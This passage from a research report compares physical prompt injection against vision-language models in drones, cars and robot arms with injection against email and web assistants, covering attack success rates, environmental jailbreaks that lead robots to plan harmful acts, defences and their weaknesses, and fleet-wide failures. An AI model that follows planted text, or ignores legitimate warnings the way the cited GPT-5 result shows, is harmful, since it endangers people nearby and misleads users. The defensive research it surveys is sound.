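|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.75% | 71.38% | 0% | 52.22% | 21.88% |
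| Driving | 81.78% | 81.92% | 2.08% | 51.25% | 33.08% |
| Tracking a car | 92.00% | 91.00% | 0% | 66.50% | 15.00% |

The signs worked almost as well on new images, so an attacker does not need to know exactly what the camera will see. Signs tailored to a single landing image worked better on that image (84.35%) but much worse on new ones (48.44%). In the driving task, InternVL already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

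Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and tested them against a small robotic car in a university corridor. A second robot blocked the car's path, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly chose to continue in 4.28% of cases with no sign, 87.76% with a sign on the robot ahead, and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. InternVL's rates were 17.40%, 54.29% and 42.14%, respectively.

GPT-4o's explanations in this test described the robot ahead, noted that moving could cause a collision, and then treated the sign as evidence that the way was clear, rather than as an order. Under OpenAI's rule, a model should treat text in images as information. GPT-4o arguably did that, but the information was false. Training a model to ignore instructions from strangers would not by itself stop it from accepting their false claims.

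False labels exploit the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes how a printed label can make CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model, identify an object as whatever the label names. It cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when images contained misleading text. The decoy in the tracking task worked this way, since the car carried no instructions for the drone.

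The CHAI experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the machine's task and system prompt and could try signs on the same model beforehand. Signs made without this preparation often fail. In one driving scene, GPT-4o ignored two such signs and correctly stopped for pedestrians. In the landing task, plain lettering cut the attack's success rate from 72.75% to 25.5%. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who never interacts with the deployed system and chooses the text in advance, but still reports high success rates.

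GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and InternVL2.5 later that year. The drone and driving systems were research software. The driving test used still photographs, whereas a moving car would take many pictures of the same sign and might change its decision. In the one test that ran continuously, a simulated drone approached two roofs while its height and viewing angle kept changing. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When a falsely reassuring sign was placed on the other roof, which was strewn with debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, UC Santa Cruz's account of the work, gives an attack success rate of 68.1% for drone landing but doesn't explain why this differs from the paper's figure.

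### Ordinary notes on a table

A casual attacker would be more likely to write a note than to optimise a sign. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested 20 plain printed notes on models planning for a robot arm. The arm's task was to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. Each model received an overhead photograph of the table with a note in view and had to reply with the item to pick up and the basket to use, but no arm moved. The notes produced the intended outcome in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day had no effect.

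Each model faced 1,800 trials with an attack, made up of ten repeats of 180 combinations of note, command and table layout. The models were set to give their most likely answer, so the repeats were probably almost identical. The percentages are therefore less precise than 1,800 trials would suggest.

Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command. A more detailed command could make the robot easier to mislead. When the user spelled out the sorting rule, the notes' overall success rate on Gemini was 41.2%, compared with 21.3% when the user named only the basket. Notes that proposed a different rule never worked unless the command had stated a rule to replace.

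The models explained their plans, so the researchers could check whether each explanation mentioned the note. It did in 99.9% of successful attacks. The success rate is therefore very nearly

chance the model mentions the note × chance it complies, given that it mentions the note

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies, if it mentions it | Product | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
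| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The attacks succeed at similar rates against GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mostly overlooked the notes but usually complied with those it mentioned, while Gemini mentioned more of them and rejected nearly half. GPT-4o's resistance is more fragile because a larger or better-placed note might overcome it.

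Readable words also seem to carry over between models better than patterns do. Two of the 20 notes worked on all three models, with average success rates of 80% and 67%. By contrast, *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested faint pixel patterns designed on one Qwen model. The best patterns redirected that model about 94% of the time, but redirected GPT-4o at most 1.33% of the time. Models from different companies have all learned English but process images differently, which may also be why published sign-hiding attacks mostly failed on production cars.

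### Harmful instructions on a wall

In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing in a room could get a household robot to plan something its model should refuse, such as injuring a pet or smashing a vase. They call this an indirect environmental jailbreak, because the person who wrote the text never communicates with the robot. They tested 3,957 harmful tasks, all in simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms. The attack succeeded in 75% of them with Qwen3-VL, 59% with GPT-4o, 56% with Gemini 2.0, 21% with Claude 3.5, and about 30% with each of the two other models.

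Refusal training seems to protect less well against harmful instructions written in a room than against those in a user's request. Li and colleagues gave a model the same unmodified instructions both ways, and 29% succeeded as direct requests, compared with 57% as text in the scene. RoboPAIR, which rewrites direct requests, reached 63% on these tasks. The best success rate for text in the scene was 75%, and two existing defences, one of them a separate model that screens for harmful content, lowered it only to 52% and 65%.

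Qwen3-VL was the easiest model to mislead in this study, but a version of it was the hardest to mislead in the basket test. The most likely explanation is that the model in the basket test also had a user's command to follow, whereas the simulated robots had no other task when they read the text on the wall. Li and colleagues also optimised their wording, which was not done for the basket notes.

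Planted text can also stop a robot from doing harmless tasks. With such text in the room, GPT-4o's rate of successful plans for these tasks fell from 53% to 13%. The study reports this as a 56.6% drop, but its figures imply a drop of about 75%. The failure would be a nuisance in a home, but it could be serious in a hospital or warehouse. This effect may also be the easier one to achieve, because the attacker only has to make a harmless task look doubtful.

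### Newer models

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) comes closest, having tested planted text on 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, in the context of wearable cameras. Vulnerability varied greatly between models and tasks, and stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more resistant.

Training has made assistants much better at resisting planted text since 2024. Some of that training probably helps with signs too, but probably less, because the software around an assistant can mark an e-mail as the output of a tool, while a camera image arrives as a single block in which a warning label, an advertisement and an attacker's note all have the same status. OpenAI's rule is to treat the whole image as untrusted. That works for an assistant looking at a screenshot, but a car that followed the rule would have to treat traffic signs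 as untrusted too.

A good score against attacks can be misleading. In Chang and colleagues' comparison of defences, GPT-5 (2025) never followed the misleading text they added to images, but it also ignored 96% of the legitimate warnings.

### Road closures and advertisements

Samarakoon and colleagues tested a defence in which software located the text in each photograph and painted over it before the model received the image. None of 5,400 attacks succeeded, and the robot sorted fruit as well as before because that task involves no reading. The defence would not suit a robot that fetches medicine, which has to read labels, or a car, which has to read signs such as "Road Closed".

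Chang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three street scenes that contain the same instruction to turn right. In one scene it guides the car around a roadblock, in another it is on a sign unrelated to the car's journey, and in the third someone has put it up to send the car over a cliff. A filter that checks only the words cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires considering where the sign is, who probably put it there and what would happen if the car complied. Human drivers make these judgments constantly, and a convincing sign can fool them too.

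To measure both kinds of error, the study gave seven models a user's instruction and an image containing either a legitimate warning or misleading text. A model counted as following the text if its plan was closer to the text than to what the user wanted. Most models detected the text more than 80% of the time, so when they failed to act on a warning, it was mostly because they misjudged it rather than because they couldn't read it.

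The study's defence calls the same model three times. In the first call, the model lists all the writing and symbols in the image. In the second, it compares the list with the user's instruction and the safety rules for the setting, and classifies the writing as a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the task. In the third, it makes the plan. Legitimate writing overrides the user's instruction, and the model is told to ignore any other writing.

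| Model | Misled, no defence | Heeded warnings, no defence | Misled, with defence | Heeded warnings, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Both the listing and the judging were necessary. With the listing alone, Gemini was misled in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5%, so drawing a model's attention to text can make the text more likely to mislead it. With the judging alone, Gemini and Claude followed almost no warnings. A simpler filter that removed every instruction it found in the image blocked all the misleading text on GPT-4o, but it also blocked all the warnings.

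Most of these results come from an image-editing task, where the legitimate warning was a copyright notice or a request not to alter the picture. The evidence for robots, cars and drones consists of individual examples. A robot arm running GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint, and on another occasion stopped work because of a phrase in a nearby artwork. The defence corrected both mistakes. Given edited street photographs, an unprotected model decided to turn right because of an advertisement and to drive on past a "Road Closed" sign. With the defence, the model made the correct decision in both cases, and it also chose the correct roof in a copy of the drone-landing attack.

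The defence's first call turns the writing on a sign into text that the second call reads, so a sign can carry an injection aimed at the judge. Chang and colleagues noticed this with signs that falsely reported the task as finished. They argue that an attack is harder when it must fool two stages, but they used the same model for both, and earlier defences against injection looked just as effective until someone designed attacks against them.

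Three calls also take longer than one. If each took half a second, a car at 30 miles an hour would travel 20 metres before the plan was ready. That delay may be acceptable when a robotaxi has already stopped at an unusual roadblock, but not when a child runs into the road. Chang and colleagues suggest training smaller, faster models for the first two steps.

The judge also can't verify who put up a "Road Closed" sign, just as a robotaxi can't verify who placed a traffic cone. UC Santa Cruz reports that the CHAI team plans to study ways of authenticating written instructions. An operator could check a closure against the road authority's list, and a factory could put a signed code on the notices its robots must obey. Neither method would help with the handwritten note about wet paint, because nobody would think to register it.

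### Safety layers that can veto the model

Another kind of protection limits what the machine does with the model's plan, because the model will sometimes be wrong. Lui Sha described the general idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, while a much simpler one monitors the machine and takes over if it approaches a dangerous state.

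For a car, the simple controller could compare the distance to the nearest obstacle in its path with the distance it needs to stop:

*s* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance *s* is about 22 metres. If lidar measures an obstacle closer than that, the car brakes regardless of the language model's output. A sign cannot change any number in the formula, because this layer does not process text. An attacker using a sign would also have to attack the lidar to prevent the car from braking.

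In December 2025, Waymo said its driving software uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning car. A separate layer checks the paths that the software generates. The published tests of attacks on language models mostly scored the model's own decision, so they do not show how often a machine with such a layer would have carried it out.

How much the layer helps depends on what the attacker wants. The table applies a distance check to outcomes from the studies above. No experiment has tested these combinations, so the answers are judgments.

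| What the text led the model to do | Would a distance check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Drive into the robot ahead | Yes |
| Turn across a street with pedestrians | Yes, if the sensors detect them |
| Land on a roof covered in debris | Probably, if the drone measures the surface below it |
| Follow the wrong car | No |
| Leave the route because of an advertisement | No |
| Put fruit in the wrong basket | No |

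The check prevents collisions but has no information about the user's goal. Ordinary software can add some of that by comparing each turn with the planned route, or by limiting a robot arm to the objects and baskets its user named. The CaMeL design similarly limits an office assistant to steps that follow from the user's request. Samarakoon and colleagues tested a looser check of this kind, in which a second call to the same model compared the plan with the original command. It cut successful attacks from 27.0% to 4.1% on GPT-4o and from 29.4% to 2.9% on Gemini, even though the second call received the same photograph with the note still in it. Software that never receives the image would be harder to mislead, but it could not adapt when a real road closure blocked the planned route.

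Such layers also do little against someone who only wants the machine to stop, since they usually respond to a threat by stopping it. A robot arm can safely wait for a person to remove the note, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, and a drone that rejects every roof as a landing site must still land before its battery runs out.

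## Reach, cost and harm of attacks on the two classes

The total damage from an attack depends on its success rate, how many systems it reaches and how much harm each success does. The expected number of successes is

*N* × *s* × *p*

where *N* is the number of systems that take in the planted input, *s* is the share of them that are susceptible, and *p* is the chance of success against a susceptible one.

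### A message to a million inboxes and a sign at one junction

An attack emailed to a million people whose assistants read their mail would hijack 1,000 assistants if it succeeded in 0.1% of the inboxes. That rate is only illustrative, but it matches Claude Fable 5.1's one-try result on Gray Swan's benchmark, which contains only attacks that had already worked. Spam filters would delete many of the emails, but many people use assistants that are easier to hijack.

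Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to measure how often such instructions work. Models complied in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials when given a page with its structure intact, and smaller models complied in up to 8% when given plain text. These rates are only a rough guide to more harmful attacks, because more than half of the instructions found on the web only tried to make a model produce rubbish, which a model may do more readily than forward private mail.

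Now suppose that 10,000 cars pass a junction each day, and 2% of them are a model that misses an altered sign there. The sign affects 200 cars a day, so after five days it has worked 1,000 times, as many as the message, but mostly on the same commuters. To reach another thousand drivers, the attacker has to alter signs at other junctions, whereas the sender of the message only needs another million addresses. The attacker also can't count on 2% of cars missing the sign, since most altered signs failed on every production car in the published tests.

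There are even fewer robotaxis. Waymo had 4,488 in November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need to send about 4.5 million messages to hijack that many assistants.

Misleading a car with an altered sign may cost only five times as much as hijacking an assistant by e-mail. If bulk e-mail costs 10 cents per thousand messages, a million messages cost $100, or 10 cents for each of 1,000 hijacked assistants. If an altered sign costs $100 in printing and travel and affects 200 cars, each car costs 50 cents. However, altering ten signs requires ten trips, and a camera or a passer-by may see the attacker on each one. A hijacked assistant may also return something the attacker can sell, while nobody makes money when a car misses a stop sign.

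Attackers on the web already save effort by reusing templates. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 planted instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates. The most common template appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

### Presence, failed tries and harm

Some attacks on vehicles go through the maker's servers or app and don't require the attacker to be at the roadside, so the table puts them in a separate column.

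| | Text that assistants read | Altered sign or object | Command through a maker's servers or app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems within reach | Every assistant that reads it | Susceptible vehicles that pass | Possibly every vehicle connected to the service |
| Cost of the next target | Almost nothing | Little at the same site; another trip for a new one | Almost nothing |
| Must the attacker be present? | No | Yes, to place it | No |
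| Who might notice failed tries? | The provider, if it looks for a pattern; seldom the user | Anyone who looks at the sign; seldom the carmaker | The company, from its server logs |
| Typical harm | Stolen data, fraud, deleted files | Usually none; at worst a collision | Theft, tracking or disruption |
| Can it be undone? | Files and some payments, yes; leaked data, no | The sign, yes; an injury, no | Access, yes; a stolen car or a recorded location, often not |

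The Kia flaw, which exposed millions of cars, belongs in the last column. Radio interference fits none of the columns well, because a transmitter must be within range but can affect every receiver in range at once.

The number of successful attacks is also a poor measure of harm. In its cost-benefit guidance, the US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at more than $13 million. By that measure, the 1,000 hijacked assistants would have to cost their users over $13,000 each to equal one fatal crash. Most private mailboxes contain nothing worth that much, although an assistant that can make payments for a company could lose more in a single transfer. But nearly all cars that miss a sign would pass the junction without hitting anything. Estimating the harm therefore requires the chance of a crash per missed sign, which no published test has measured.

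### When a whole fleet fails together

The main objection to treating vehicle attacks as local is that a fleet shares its software. In Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses, for example, the recall report published by NHTSA (2025) estimates that the defect was present in all 3,067 vehicles in the fleet. It arrived with a software release on 20 August and lasted until the release of 5 November, 77 days later.

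In the formula, shared software pushes *s* towards 1 or 0. A sign that fools one Waymo will probably fool the next, but it reaches only the cars that pass, so *N* stays small. Assistants also share software, on a larger scale. If a million inboxes have the same assistant, messages with an average success rate of 0.1% might each hijack about 1,000 of them. At the other extreme, one message in a thousand might hijack all million and the rest none. The second case is much more dangerous and would be harder to detect in a test, because most test messages would fail completely.

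Several fleets have also stopped together without an attacker. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a surge of questions to remote staff created a backlog.

If each question takes 30 seconds, seventy agents can answer 140 a minute. If the cars sent 200 a minute, the queue would grow by 60 every minute, and after half an hour a new question would wait about 13 minutes. The 200 and the 30 seconds are invented, but the queue would grow at any rate above the agents' capacity. Enough staff to help cars that run into trouble at different times may therefore be too few if all the cars need help at once.

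*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transport authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled during San Francisco's December power outage and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The 1,500 figure probably counts stoppages, not separate cars, because that many cars would have been about half of Waymo's national fleet. Citing Waymo's data, Wang (2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Cars also blocked one another, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, points out that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

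Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional outage, so cars don't have to send a request at each dark signal, which should prevent the backlog of requests. This also adds an input channel that reaches many cars at once, so checks on who can use it matter more than they do for advice to a single car.

The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more abrupt, with at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopping in the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later, attributes it to a break in communication with Baidu's cloud platform. The service returned to parts of the city in August, but Baidu had not explained the cause or its repairs by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).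 San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that China had suspended robotaxi permits for several months before restoring them in July.

San Francisco had two smaller episodes in 2026. On the Fourth of July, Waymo cars stuck in gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. On 18 November, several more stalled on flooded streets. Waymo had reduced its fleet ahead of the storm and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026).

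These events are good evidence that one cause can stop many robotaxis, but weak evidence that a roadside attack could. The affected cars shared a power grid, a remote-assistance centre, a cloud link or the weather. An attacker would have to disable something many cars depend on, which is far harder than altering a sign. None of the stoppages made cars drive dangerously at speed.

### What happens when a system stops

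An assistant that suspects an attack can decline to act, and the user usually loses only time. The main exception is an agent that stops halfway through a job, for example after cancelling one flight but before booking another.

A robotaxi's equivalent is the *minimal risk manoeuvre*, the fallback it uses when it can't continue normally, and the details of this fallback matter. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the cars did not pull over and that some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. 凤凰网 describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The car's emergency button and phone failed to bring help, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger. Nobody reported any injuries. SFCTA reports that stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and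 got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

A better fallback is for a car that loses its link to continue to a safe stopping place. Waymo designs its cars to do this, and a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require similar behaviour. The car's own system would have to handle the situation when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This removes one shared cause of failure, but a car whose own sensors have failed may still have to stop where it is.

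The safest default response to a suspected attack differs by system. A developer can make an office assistant stop at the slightest suspicion with little disruption, but a car that did the same would let pranksters easily block a road. A drone may have only minutes before its battery runs low and it must land, and if it doesn't know its position, it may not be able to choose where.

### How fast a repair reaches everyone

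An assistant's provider can update the software on its own servers without users having to do anything. In November 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw that let planted content bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting meant to reduce the risk of data theft. OpenAI had already patched the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

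A provider that can act quickly may not do so. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher's attack on Grok still leaked users' data in August, although the company had known about it since June. Anyone who runs a downloaded model has to install the repaired version themselves.

A vehicle recall in the United States can be quick, because it is a legal declaration that a vehicle has a safety defect and doesn't require the car to be brought in. Waymo owns its fleet and can update all of it remotely. In June 2026, it reported on the 12th that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones, began installing new software on the 16th, and resumed freeway driving on the 25th, according to NHTSA's record of the recall, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

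| Waymo recall | What Waymo changed, and when | When it told NHTSA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | New software, 5 November 2025 | December 2025 | A car passed a bus again in January, after a wrong answer from a remote agent |
| Flooded fast roads | Weather limits and new maps, 20 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Final remedy still in development at the time of filing |
| Freeway construction zones | New software from 16 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Similar incidents in October and November |
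| Failing to stay stopped for police signals | New software, 17 September 2026 | November 2026 | Repaired before the recall |
| Closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, November 2026 | November 2026 | No final remedy by 30 November |

In four of the five cases Waymo acted before it filed the recall, so the filing date can make a repair look later than it was. Waymo acted fastest in the flood case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that it changed its operations on 20 April, the same day an empty car encountered a flooded 40-mph road. That change kept cars away from flooded roads but did not make them able to handle one. The police-signal dates come from 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), which describes the recall as covering software older than the September update.

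In both classes, a company can fix one fault in days and then spend years on the general problem. After the June update, Waymo still recorded eight incidents in closed lanes in construction zones between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers, with no collisions. Google treats indirect prompt injection as a continuing task.

Privately owned cars take longer to update than robotaxis. Many makers can send updates remotely, but owners may postpone installing them, and older cars may need a visit to a dealer.

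### Attacks in use

Most attacks with a published success rate took place in laboratories or in tests the target's maker arranged. The record of malicious use looks quite different.

There is now plenty of evidence that people plant instructions for assistants, but much less that the instructions work. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages in their main source, or about one in 124,000. Many came from site owners defending themselves. About 4,100 were meant to stop a model from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions were meant to steal data.

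Other evidence suggests that serious attempts are growing from this low base. Google repeated its scan of archived web pages over several months and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten meant, for example, to commit financial fraud, destroy data or steal the keys that programs use to log in to services. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August.

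The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the machines they ran on, and promised to stop after this became public. The company described the prompts as part of its measures against abuse, but the agents' owners had not asked for their data to be collected. A filter that trusts well-known companies would have let the prompts through.

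Most malicious incidents on record for vehicles involve crude methods, such as cones, blocked cars and vandalism. No publicly known crash on a public road was caused by a sign altered to fool software or a laser aimed at a lidar. Military drones are the exception among embodied systems, because jamming and spoofing are routine in war and cause heavy losses.

Incident databases give only a rough picture of these differences, because a count of their entries would mix malfunctions, demonstrations and crimes. Both OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) and the AI Incident Database list the Wuhan stoppage as a system failure, without an attacker. The OECD register also lists Johann Rehberger's demonstration against Gemini's memory under a title that mentions hackers, although he was a researcher testing the product.

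### What goes unreported

When a robotaxi blocks a junction, someone usually films it, but the public may still not learn how long it stood there or why. In January 2026 Waymo would not say how many of its cars had stalled in the power cut or when, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the city's hearing in March, it again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Cars that misread a sign without crashing are even less likely to appear in a public record, since the driver may blame the software or never notice.

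Data theft can leave no visible sign. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how attackers took users' prompts from three companies that host AI models for months before outside researchers caught them. The attackers targeted the hosts and did not plant instructions for a model, but the case shows how long users can lose data without knowing. A hijacked assistant may be even harder to detect because it sends the data from an authorised account.

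The web scans also have large gaps. They don't cover private mailboxes, and Google's archive leaves out most social media. Both scans looked for known phrases, so they would tend to miss attacks with original wording, which careful attackers have the most reason to use. The known record therefore probably understates attacks on assistants more than it does attacks on vehicles, although nobody has measured either shortfall.
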